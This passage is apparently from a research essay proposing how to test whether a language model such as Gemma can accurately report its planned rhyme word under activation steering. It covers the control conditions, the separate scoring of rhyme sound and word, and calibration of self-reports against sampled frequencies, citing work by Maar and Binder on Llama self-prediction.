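A "yes" in both columns would still need a control, because steering might make the model more likely to write "stick" in answer to any question. Researchers could apply the same steering and ask the model to name any word that rhymes with "brick". If it gave "stick" just as often, the model's answer about its plan would not be specifically about that plan. Asking which word another poet would use to end the line would also help separate a forecast of the text from a prediction about the model itself.

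The steering may be too weak for this design, because Maar and colleagues found it harder to change the word within a rhyme family than to change the rhyme. The experiment would therefore need many couplets and many samples of each. It should also score the rhyme sound separately from the word. If the state at the line break represents only "-ick", the model could truthfully report that it planned to rhyme with "brick" without having planned a particular word.

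Samples would also show whether the reports reflect uncertainty. If Gemma ended the line with "trick" in 60% of runs and "stick" in 30%, a model with access to its own plan should report them in roughly those proportions. Binder and colleagues found something similar when they asked Llama to predict the second character of its answers. Training Llama on its own behaviour reduced the average difference between its predictions and the true frequencies from 23 points to 8.7.
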